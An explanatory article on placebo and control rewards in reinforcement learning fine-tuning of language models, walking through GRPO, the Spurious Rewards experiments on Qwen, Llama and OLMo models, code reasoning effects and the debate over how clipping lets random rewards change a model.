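# Placebo and control rewards in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

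## What a control reward is and why it is needed

Language models learn most of what they can do in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning can greatly raise scores on mathematics and programming tests. Developers usually credit the reward for this improvement because it separates right answers from wrong ones.

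A control reward, which some researchers call a placebo, tests whether a model's improvement depends on a particular ingredient of the reward, usually the correctness of the answer. Researchers take a second copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning and train it on the same questions with the same settings, but with a reward that leaves out that ingredient. The substitute reward can even be random, like a coin toss. If the reward leaves out correctness and the second copy improves as much as the first, the improvement did not depend on information about correct answers.

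Much of the current debate goes back to *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, random rewards raised a mathematics model's test score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards for correct answers.

### Why a higher score is not enough

A typical experiment tests a model before and after training. Training involves much more than giving the model information about right answers. In each round, Shao and colleagues had the model write 16 responses to each of 64 questions, 1,024 in all, and then used those responses to adjust the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) eight times.

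Adjustments of this kind can raise a score without adding knowledge. Suppose a model already knows two methods for solving equations, one more reliable than the other. Training that happens to make it use the more reliable method more often will raise its score. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

Training can also raise a model's score by giving it practice in the expected answer format. An automatic scorer has to find the final answer before grading it, and under the standard prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the experiment above, has to put that answer inside a "\boxed{}" command. Before any reinforcement learning, the scorer could read only 78.9% of the model's responses, and the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. If the unreadable responses were right as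 often as the readable ones, perfect formatting alone would add about 13 points. Shao and colleagues doubt that format explains much of the model's performance, and their comparison of prompts offers some support. A prompt that made 93.1% of responses readable raised accuracy to 61.6%, while another that made only 84.1% readable raised it to 68.8%.

The prompt that reached 68.8% was a paragraph of Latin placeholder text. Without any training, it raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did under the standard prompt. A starting score can be low simply because the prompt suits the model badly, and training that only makes up for the prompt then looks like an improvement in mathematical ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores reported in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised figures for the same models. They argue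 that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which shows the model a few solved examples first.

Scores also vary by chance, especially on small tests. AIME, a set of hard competition problems, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. Shao and colleagues averaged scores over eight attempts at each question and still cautioned that differences below about two points may not be meaningful.

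Researchers can account for the effects of the prompt and of chance by repeating the test on the starting model with several prompts. The effects of sampling and updating appear only when they train a model, so they also need a second training run with a different reward.

### One step of GRPO

Most experiments in this field use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check the result by comparing the final answer with an answer key or by running the model's code against tests. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, which makes it a ground-truth reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checkers, notes that the reward appeals for practical reasons, since it is cheap and needs no human annotation.

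Most of these experiments also use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second model, about the same size as the first, to estimate how good a response was likely to be. GRPO drops the second model and instead compares responses to the same question with one another.

A step begins with sampling. The model writes a group of G responses, or rollouts, to one question; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question. The checker gives each rollout i a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward relative to the group:

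A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / standard deviation(r_1, …, r_G)

Every token (a word or a fragment of one) in the rollout receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of those tokens in that context if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. The algorithm maximises the average of this ratio times the advantage. Clipping limits how much changes in the ratio can increase this objective in one round of updates. Many versions of the algorithm also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but Shao and colleagues turned the penalty off to avoid complicating their comparison.

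If the checker accepts only the first and last rollouts in a group of four, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update favours everything in the two accepted rollouts, including wording and layout that did not help get the answer right. If the checker accepts only the first rollout, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The accepted rollout then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.

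If all four rewards are equal, each one equals the group's mean, so the advantages are zero and the question contributes no update, whether the model got it right four times or wrong four times. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator, or set the advantage to zero, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Gupta and Joshi note that such groups are common even with a correct checker, because a model solves some questions every time and others never.

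### Random rewards: nothing on average, something in each run

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a random reward as 1 or 0 with equal probability, independent of the question and the response. Shao and colleagues also tried unequal probabilities.

Subtracting the group's mean reward prevents a random reward from helping a fairly good model simply because most of the responses it rewards are correct. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts are correct and coin flips reward eight of the 16. On average, six correct rollouts get a positive advantage and six get a negative one, so the pushes for and against correct answers balance.

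The general argument takes two steps. With a fair coin, the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 are exactly as likely as their mirror image 0, 1, 1, 0, and the two patterns give opposite advantages. Every pattern has such a mirror, so the advantage of any given rollout averages to zero. (With a biased coin the result still holds: the advantages in a group always add up to zero, and no rollout has better odds than another.) Now write g for the direction in which the weights must move to make a rollout more likely. Without clipping, the expected update is the average of A × g. Because the coin ignores the text, A and g are independent, and the average of the product splits:

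E[A × g] = E[A] × E[g] = 0 × E[g] = 0

Under a random reward, the updates cancel on average because the advantages are independent of the text. Under a ground-truth reward, the advantages in a group also add up to zero, but correct text gets higher advantages, so the products of advantage and gradient do not cancel and the weights move towards correct answers. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter post by a contributor to the original experiment, singles out the random reward because it was the only one in the study whose advantages did not depend on what the model wrote.

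Gupta and Joshi describe the same result using a measure of checker quality, J, which is 1 minus the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects right ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that is always wrong has J = −1. A checker that accepts answers at random with probability p accepts wrong answers at rate p and rejects right ones at rate 1 − p, so J = 0 for any p. The theoretical analysis they review predicts learning when J is positive, aimless drift when it is zero and collapse when it is negative.

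Drift still changes the model, because a run gets one sequence of coin tosses rather than the average over all of them, and each group with mixed results produces an update. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the average absolute value of the advantage. For fair coins it is about 0.81 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 16, compared with exactly 1 in a group that splits evenly. The updates are therefore about as strong as those from an informative reward, and there may be more of them. Sixteen fair coins all agree only once in 32,768 groups on average, so a copy trained on random rewards gets an update from practically every question, including those that would produce none under a ground-truth reward because the model always or never solves them.

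After the first update, the model writes slightly different responses, and the next random update starts from there. Two runs with different random rewards can therefore end up far apart. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the training code, so that the zero-average argument applied, their runs showed no meaningful improvement on average, but results varied widely with the random seed and some runs reached high accuracy. Similarly, in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), five of eight random-reward runs from one checkpoint (a saved intermediate version of a model) ended above the starting score and three ended below it. A single random-reward run is thus weak evidence in either direction, so researchers need several runs, and the spread of the results matters as much as the average.

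The argument has two gaps. First, clipping breaks the symmetry between upward and downward pushes, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Second, an average push of zero on the weights does not guarantee an average change of zero in the score. A model that starts near zero on a test can hardly get worse, so pushes that cancel in the weights may still raise its average accuracy slightly.

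### The main control conditions

Assigning rewards by coin toss removes all information from the reward. Other controls remove less, and researchers choose among them based on which explanation they want to rule out.

| Condition | What it keeps | What it removes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | The starting model, the prompt and the test | All updates | How much does the score vary with the prompt, the scorer and chance? |
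| Constant reward | The questions, the sampling and the training code | Differences in reward within a group, and with them the reward's push on the weights | Does anything in the training code other than the reward move the model? |
| Random reward | Sampling, and updates of roughly normal size | Any link between the reward and the text | How far does updating alone move the score? |
| Format reward | Updates, and a link between the reward and the form of the response | The link between the reward and correctness | How much of the gain comes from practice in the required form? |
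| Incorrect-label reward | A target answer, and the need to state an answer that the checker can read | Correct targets | Does the model improve even when every target is wrong? |
| Majority-vote reward | A target answer that is often right | The outside answer key | How much can the model gain from its own most frequent answers? |
| Yoked reward | The exact sequence of rewards that a twin copy earned | The dependence of the reward on this copy's answers | Does it matter that the model's own answers bring about its rewards? |
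| Scrambled pairing | The same collection of rewards or training targets | The match between each item and the question or response it belongs to | Does the right pairing matter, or would the same material in any order do? |

The constant reward is a trivial control in plain GRPO. Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to zero and confirmed that the model did not change. The control is useful when the training objective has other terms, such as a bonus for varied output, because these can change the model even though the reward contributes nothing.

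Shao and colleagues gave the format reward to any response with at least one non-empty box, whatever the box contained. This reward still carries some information. The prompt asks for a box, so the reward encourages the model to follow instructions, and a model that learns to finish its solution and state an answer may become more accurate. Comparing the format reward with the random reward can show whether learning to give a complete answer affects accuracy.

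Incorrect labels can still carry useful information. Shao and colleagues had the model answer each training question many times, kept the questions on which its most frequent answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that wrong answer. They suggest that a model might still benefit because many of the wrong labels are close to the true value, so the reward reinforces mostly sound reasoning, and because the model must produce an answer that the checker can extract to get the reward. The procedure also changes the mix of questions as well as the reward, since it keeps only those on which the model usually fails. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds a harsher version, the inverted reward, which gives 1 for any wrong answer and 0 for the right one (J = −1 on the scale above).

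The majority-vote reward is best understood as a weak reward. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from the starting model, took the most common one as the label, and kept the labels fixed during training. This method uses no answer key, but the most common answer is often right. Even a wrong label frequently produces the right reward. If the true answer is 12, the majority answer is 15, and a rollout ends in 9, the rollout gets 0 whether it is graded against the majority label or the answer key. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were. A gain under this reward therefore shows that the model can improve without outside answers, but not that correctness was irrelevant.

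A model that learns from a ground-truth reward earns more rewards as it improves, whereas a fair coin toss gives rewards at the same rate throughout training. Yoking removes this difference. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), the yoked copy receives its twin's rewards episode by episode, whatever it answers, so both copies have the same reward history. In scrambling, the researcher keeps the rewards or targets that the real condition would use but assigns them to the wrong items.

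### The comparison with a medical placebo

In a drug trial, patients in the placebo group take a pill without the active ingredient but otherwise receive the same care. Some of them improve, because of their expectations or because the illness would have passed anyway, so researchers attribute to the drug only the improvement beyond that of the placebo group. A control reward works the same way. Researchers train one copy of the model with the reward being studied and a second copy with the control reward, using the same sampling, updates and tests, and measure how much more the first copy improves.

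The comparison holds for the design of the experiment and fails for the substance. A sugar pill has no pharmacological action on the illness. A control reward acts on the weights, by the same mechanism and with roughly the same force as the real one, and the copy that receives it comes out as a different model. (Expectation, on the other hand, has no obvious counterpart, since a model in an ordinary run has no way of knowing which reward its trainers have chosen.)

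The gap between a model trained with ground-truth rewards and a control can overstate or understate the effect of the ground-truth rewards. If a starting model scores 40%, a copy trained with ground-truth rewards scores 50%, and a copy trained with random rewards scores 35%, the gap between the trained copies is 15 points. Ground-truth training added only 10 of those points, and the other 5 come from the drop in the control's score. If random rewards instead strengthen a good habit worth 20 points, and ground-truth rewards strengthen the same habit and add 8 more points, the gap is only 8. This understates what the ground-truth reward can do, because it might have produced all 28 points through correctness alone. Researchers therefore need the starting model's score as well as those of both trained copies, and preferably some record of how the responses changed.

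*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes a placebo that itself improved performance, though it replaced an extra prediction task that ran alongside the reward, not the reward itself. Agents that practised predicting random words reached 73.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the 69.3% of agents that practised on the true targets. A control with extra computation but no prediction task stayed at 48.9%. The prediction task therefore helped, but the content of its targets made no measurable difference.

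The effect of a control reward also depends on the starting model, so researchers cannot assume that a control result from one model holds for another. Shao and colleagues found that spurious rewards, their term for rewards with little, no or negative correlation with correctness, often gave no gain outside the Qwen family. They warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in capability. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers report random-reward and format-reward baselines and test more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

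## Random, format and wrong-answer rewards on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models

Two puzzling results led to the *Spurious Rewards* experiments. Other researchers had greatly improved Qwen mathematics models by training them either on a single problem or on problems without an answer key. In the blog post announcing their work, Shao, Li and colleagues asked how little information about the right answer a reward could provide and still produce useful training. They tried progressively less informative rewards, ending with random ones.

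### How the experiment worked

Shao and colleagues trained each model with GRPO on mathematics problems from DeepScaleR, a published collection. They compared the ground-truth, majority-vote, format, incorrect-label and random rewards described above and kept the other settings the same. The random reward was a fair coin flip. The main runs lasted 300 steps, or 2,400 weight updates.

They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which are versions of Alibaba's general Qwen2.5 models with further training on mathematics. The number at the end of each name gives the model's size in billions of weights. They then repeated the experiment on eight more models:

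- the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B;
- Meta's Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B, each in a plain version and an "Instruct" version that Meta had trained to follow instructions;
- OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and OLMo2-7B-SFT, which the institute had also trained on example answers.

OLMo's training data is public, and Shao and colleagues hoped this would help later researchers trace where a model's habits come from.

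The main test was MATH-500, with one response per question. The researchers also used AMC, a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, and the harder AIME exams from 2024 and 2025, averaging over eight attempts at each question. AIME 2025 is especially useful because its questions appeared after the release of all the models in the study.

The final scores are averages over ten neighbouring training steps, which removes only some of the noise. On a 500-question test, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so small differences between rewards mean little. The Qwen2.5-Math models received their official prompt, which asks for a boxed answer, while the other models received no instructions. This may partly explain why some of them started with very low scores.

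### Results on Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and every reward raised its score.

| Reward | Score at step 150 | Score at step 300 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 points |
| Incorrect label | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 points |
| Random | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 points |
| Format | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 points |

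These figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper by Shao and colleagues. The gains for random and ground-truth rewards are unchanged in the February 2026 revision and the ICML 2026 conference abstract.

The ranking of the two weakest rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150 the format reward was about six points ahead of the random reward, and at step 300 it was almost eight points behind. Earlier accounts also disagree on the order. The Interconnects post of May 2025 gave gains of 19.8 points for format and 15.8 for random, while a review of the paper by Graphcore Research listed 16.4 and 21.4. The order of these two rewards therefore probably means little, and neither gain should be treated as a fixed property of the reward. In every account, the ground-truth reward came first and incorrect labels beat both format and random rewards.

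Most of the improvement came early. On the 7B model, all five rewards produced large gains within the first 50 steps, though the random reward took longest to reach its final level. The 1.5B model needed about 100 steps to benefit from random rewards, and on AMC it gained only 4.9 points from them.

The incorrect-label result looks the strangest, since the model improved by 24.1 points while earning rewards only for answers that the researchers had classed as wrong. Shao and colleagues note in their slides that a few of the labels were variants of the correct answer that the answer extractor had failed to recognise, which may explain part of the gain. They also offer the two explanations given earlier.

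On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, format rewards 10.3, and incorrect-label and random rewards 10.2 each. Ten points is about three more correct answers per attempt at the test.

On AIME 2025, by contrast, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, so a spurious reward had less existing knowledge to bring out. Alternatively, the models may have already seen many of the older test questions, which a later section discusses. Under either explanation, random rewards nearly match ground-truth rewards on MATH-500 but not on newer, harder problems, so testing only on MATH-500 would underestimate how much information about correct answers adds.

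### Results on other models

All the rewards except the random one, including the reward for incorrect labels, also clearly helped both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-7B started at 41.6% on MATH-500 and gained as much as 34.4 points.

Ground-truth rewards raised OLMo2-7B's score by 15.5 points, from 9.0% to 24.5%. None of the other rewards gave it a meaningful gain, and some lowered its score, in at least one case by more than six points, to below 3%. A drop this large from such a low start could come from a change in how the model presents its answers as easily as from a loss of mathematical skill.

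Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8%. Ground-truth and majority-vote rewards each raised its score by just over seven points. Format rewards, incorrect-label rewards, random rewards and training on a single example all lowered it, by as much as 11.5 points. Majority voting therefore helped one model outside the Qwen family, which makes sense because the majority answer often matches the answer key.

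Shao and colleagues conclude that a model's response to a reward depends on what it learned in pretraining. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, and smaller models were less likely to benefit from spurious rewards, such as random rewards. The researchers conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge that these rewards can bring out. Comparing the families supports the pretraining explanation but cannot prove it, because Qwen, Llama and OLMo models differ in many other ways, including their starting scores and how they respond to a missing prompt.

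Shao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested two published training methods on all ten models. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards agreement with the model's current majority answer. One-shot reinforcement learning trains on one problem with its correct answer. Both methods worked well on Qwen models and often gave no gain on others.

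However, the one-shot comparison may be too harsh. The method's original developers had warned that different models may need different training examples, but Shao and colleagues used the same example for every model because searching for better ones would have taken too many resources. They also left out a term in the training objective that encourages varied output. Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500 with their version of one-shot training, whereas the model released by the original developers scored 71.2%. A method can appear to fail on a new model partly because nobody has adapted it to that model.

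Shao and colleagues also tested three models that their developers had already trained with reinforcement learning. The two Qwen Instruct models barely improved under any reward, even ground truth, probably because earlier training had already produced most of the available gain. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B improved on MATH-500 with ground-truth rewards but gained little on the harder tests. Control rewards are of little use on models like the two Qwen Instruct models, because if ground-truth training adds nothing, a random reward can match it without showing where gains come from.

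### Reasoning in code without running it

To find out what spurious rewards were changing, Shao and colleagues read responses the models gave before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B used what they call code reasoning in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, writing Python code as part of the solution although it had no way to run it.

One problem was to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a short program for the distance formula, gave its output as 10.816653826391969, and then worked out the exact answer, 3√13. The decimal is correct, but the program was never run. The model predicted the digits as text, the same way it predicts words. Interconnects reports that OpenAI's o3 model, working without code, got this number right to about eight decimal places, while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model made an error in the fourth.

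Whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes code depends on how a question is worded. When Shao and colleagues asked for the base-six equivalent of 999, the model wrote code and predicted an output of 4323 instead of the correct 4343. When they changed 999 to 1000, it wrote similar code and got the answer right. They then reworded the original problem, asking how to represent 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5, and the model reached the correct answer by ordinary division, without code. They infer that the model saw many code-assisted solutions during pretraining and writes code when a question resembles them. This inference rests on a handful of examples, and Alibaba has not published the training data needed to check it.

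Responses with Python code were more likely to be correct for some models and less likely for others. In the table below, "prose" means a response without Python code.

| Model | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy in prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

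(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the June 2025 version gives a prose accuracy of 28.0% in one place and 35.0% in another. Only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score of 49.4%.)

Shao and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo2-7B-SFT "Bad-Code" models because they often write code and are less accurate when they do. The evidence for OLMo2-7B-SFT is thin because it answered only ten of the 500 questions (2%) in prose, four of them correctly (40.0%). OLMo2-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the Llama models wrote no code.

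During training, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that contained code rose along with accuracy. Under random rewards the share rose gradually, eventually reaching 95.6%, while under the other four rewards it reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under ground-truth rewards, the use of code later fell again as the model became better at solving problems in prose. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that accurate rewards taught the model something beyond a preference for code.

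A simple calculation shows how much a change of method could explain by itself. Suppose the model had moved from 65.0% code to 95.6% code while its accuracy with each method stayed the same:

0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

This is about 10 points above the starting score, whereas random rewards added 21.4 points. Using code more often can therefore account for roughly half the gain, unless the problems the model switched to solving in code were easier to solve that way than the ones it already solved in code.

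### Which problems the model learned to solve

Shao and colleagues looked more closely by sorting the 500 test problems into four groups, according to whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code or prose before training and at step 150. They then calculated how much each group contributed to the overall gain:

contribution = extra problems solved in the group / extra problems solved in the whole test

Under random rewards, the model switched from prose to code on 142 problems, and its accuracy on them rose from 23.9% to 69.0%. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.8%, a net loss of nine problems that could easily be due to chance. Random rewards thus made the model use code more often without making it noticeably better at reasoning in code.

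Because the percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems, it is possible to work out the net number of extra problems solved in each group. (For random rewards, the paper's figure prints group sizes that do not match its own totals, so the sizes used here are the ones that do.)

| Reward | Code both times | Code to prose | Prose to code | Prose both times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
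| Ground truth | +14 | +32 | +36 | +62 | +144 |
| Majority vote | +24 | +14 | +68 | +29 | +135 |
| Incorrect label | +28 | +4 | +71 | +18 | +121 |
| Format | +21 | −2 | +83 | +8 | +110 |
| Random | −9 | +7 | +64 | +16 | +78 |

Averaged over the five rewards, Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the gain to problems that the model switched from answering in prose to answering in code. Random and ground-truth rewards produced similar-looking gains on MATH-500, but these problems made up 82% of the net gain under random rewards and only 25% under ground-truth rewards. With ground truth, the largest group of newly solved problems were ones that the model had answered in prose both before and after training. By step 150, the model trained with ground-truth rewards was using code on only 47% of the problems, less than before training, and still had the highest score of the five.

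The breakdown is also evidence against the view that code explains the gain from random rewards. On the 33 problems where the model used prose both before and after training, its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 93.9%. This increase of 48 percentage points is slightly larger than the 45-point increase on problems where the model switched to code. Under every reward, accuracy rose by at least 34 points on the problems where the model kept using prose.

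This comparison also has weaknesses. The group has only 33 problems, and the researchers could form it only after training, when the model may have kept using prose on the problems that suited prose. The group's higher starting accuracy, 45.5% against 23.9%, suggests some selection of that kind. Even so, something other than code must have helped the model with problems it first answered in prose. Some of the 64 extra problems in the prose-to-code group might be due to the same unknown improvement rather than to the change of method.

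On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, problems that moved from prose to code accounted for 78.7% of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92.2% of its responses before training, but used it badly. Under the three rewards that reduced its use of code (ground truth, majority vote and incorrect labels), 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it switched from code to prose. For OLMo2-7B-SFT, only ground-truth and majority-vote rewards reduced the use of code. Training on an informative reward can thus lead a model towards whichever method works better for it, but the random reward did not move Qwen2.5-7B or OLMo2-7B-SFT away from code, which worked worse for them.

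### Less repetition

Repetition mattered as well as code. Before training, the Qwen2.5-Math models were more likely than the Llama and OLMo models to repeat themselves, and a response that keeps repeating the same text may never reach a final answer. Shao and colleagues found that responses with code often avoided this problem.

Another test of the effect used a different reward that ignored correctness. The reward gave 0 to any response that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 to every other response. It improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but other models gained little or got worse.

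The result could explain the improvement on problems that stayed in prose, because a model that repeats itself less can finish more of its solutions. It also makes the benefit of code harder to interpret. If responses with code are more accurate partly because they repeat less, some of the difference between 60.9% and 28.0% comes from finishing the solution rather than from reasoning in Python. Shao and colleagues did not separate these effects, and they present code reasoning as a case study rather than a complete explanation.

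### Changing the amount of code directly

Code use and accuracy could be correlated even if writing code didn't improve accuracy. For example, a model might write code mainly on problems that are easy for it. Shao and colleagues therefore directly changed how much code the models wrote, first by increasing it.

The simplest method needed no training. They forced each response to begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." (A later post, the Spurious Rewards team's *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, instead describes adding the sentence to the user's prompt, which is a weaker intervention because the model can ignore it.)

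| Model | Change in MATH-500 score (points) | Score with the Python sentence | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
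| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

As Shao and colleagues had expected, the sentence raised the scores of models that already used code well and sharply lowered those of most others. Qwen2.5-1.5B was an exception, since it never wrote code before the intervention, yet its score rose by ten points. The researchers conjecture that it is better at code reasoning than Qwen2.5-7B, but they could not explain why two models with the same pretraining data should differ.

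The experiment shows that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B to use Python can raise its score by 15 points without changing the weights, but not that the gain requires code. The placeholder Latin described earlier raised the same model's score to 68.8%, more than the Python prompt did. Part of the 15-point gain might therefore come from the standard prompt suiting the model badly, so that many changes to the start of a response would have helped.

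In the second method, Shao and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python" and 0 for all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was using code in more than 99% of its responses. Both Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced sentence, while other models improved only to a limited extent. Because the reward does not depend on whether an answer is right, this is direct evidence that strengthening one existing behavior can produce a large gain on these models.

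Shao and colleagues then tested the opposite change. They rewarded a response only if it met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". If a reward works mainly by getting the model to write more code, this restriction should remove its benefit.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were mixed:

- The format reward no longer improved the model.
- The incorrect-label reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. On AMC and AIME it still helped, but less.
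- The ground-truth reward continued to produce gains.

The incorrect-label result is the hardest to explain by increased use of code. Rewarding wrong answers raised the model's MATH-500 score by the usual amount even when responses containing code earned no reward. A spurious reward can therefore produce a large gain without increasing the use of code. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training brought out other useful habits, such as repeating itself less.

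The format result supports their explanation, but less strongly than it may seem. A reward that forbids code not only stops the use of code from rising above 65% but also pushes the model towards prose, where its accuracy was only 28.0% at the start. The format reward could still have helped in some other way, with the switch to a less accurate method cancelling the benefit. Keeping the use of code at its original level would have been a cleaner test.

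Forbidding code had the opposite effect on models that used it badly. The ordinary format and incorrect-label rewards lowered OLMo2-7B-SFT's score, but with the ban on code they raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-7B also often did better with the ban. These results support the claim that a spurious reward can help or harm a model depending on which of the model's habits it strengthens. They also show that a reward that lowers a non-Qwen model's score can raise it when combined with one extra condition on the form of the response.

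Shao and colleagues report results under the ban on code for format, incorrect-label and ground-truth rewards, but not for random rewards. A random reward with this ban would no longer be random, because responses in prose would earn more on average than responses with code. The evidence that code caused the gain from random rewards is therefore indirect. Random rewards increased code use, and increasing code use by other means raised the same model's score.

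The experiments also do not establish why random rewards increase the use of code. Code's initial frequency alone does not explain the increase, because without clipping, random rewards encourage and discourage a common behavior equally on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase to clipping, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

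## The dispute over how random rewards can change a model

Without clipping, the updates from random rewards cancel out on average, yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping stops the updates from cancelling out and favours text the model was already likely to write. Chen and colleagues think clipping is too weak to do this, and that stronger models improve because a random reward for a wrong answer does them less harm. In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attribute the gain to shortcuts in the training algorithm.

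The groups also got different results. Shao and colleagues report consistent gains when clipping is on, while the other two groups saw some runs improve and others get worse.

### How clipping could favour likely text

For a single token, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

J = min(R × A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

R is the ratio of the token's current probability to its original one, A is the advantage, and ε is the clipping limit, which Shao and colleagues set to 0.2. The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2.

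J stops growing once R rises above 1.2 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if it is negative. Beyond these limits, clipping removes updates that would move the token's probability further from its original value, but keeps updates that would bring it back.

Under a random reward, positive and negative advantages balance. Let μ be half the average absolute advantage, which is about 0.48 for fair coins in groups of 16, and let ∇R be the change in the weights that makes the token more likely. Shao and colleagues derive the expected update:

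- +μ × ∇R if R is below 0.8;
- 0 if R is between 0.8 and 1.2;
- −μ × ∇R if R is above 1.2.

The average push on a token's probability is zero only while that probability stays within 20% of its original value. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches the same result for a checker that randomly gives the wrong verdict half the time.

As described so far, clipping would slow the model's changes without pushing it in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping also favours likely text, and their argument depends on the limits being proportional to the original probability.

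| Original probability | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The token at 0.90 never reaches its upper limit, because no probability can exceed 1. It can rise almost to 1 without any average push back down, and if it falls below 0.72, the average push is upwards. The token at 0.05 is pushed down on average as soon as it passes 0.06. Random updates that make an unlikely token more likely therefore tend to be temporary, while those that strengthen a likely token can last. Over many rounds, this could shift more of the model's probability onto what it already tends to write.

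Shao and colleagues expect this effect in any model, but they expect it to improve accuracy only where the favoured behaviours work well, as code reasoning usually does for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

However, the argument does not obviously apply to code reasoning. The upper limit has no effect on a token only if the token's original probability is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, but the model used code in 65% of its responses. If the choice between code and prose came down to a single token with a probability of 0.65, that token would have an upper limit of 0.78.

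Clipping is also limited to some of the updates. Each batch of 1,024 responses is split into eight groups of 128, and each group is used for one update. In the first update, the weights have not yet changed, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. It can matter only in the other seven.

### The tests by Shao and colleagues

If random rewards work through the training algorithm, the exact probability of a reward should not matter much. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.001 and 0. The probability of 0 had no effect. With the other probabilities, accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated at first, then rose by 15 to 20 points and stayed high, though some runs took longer to reach that level.

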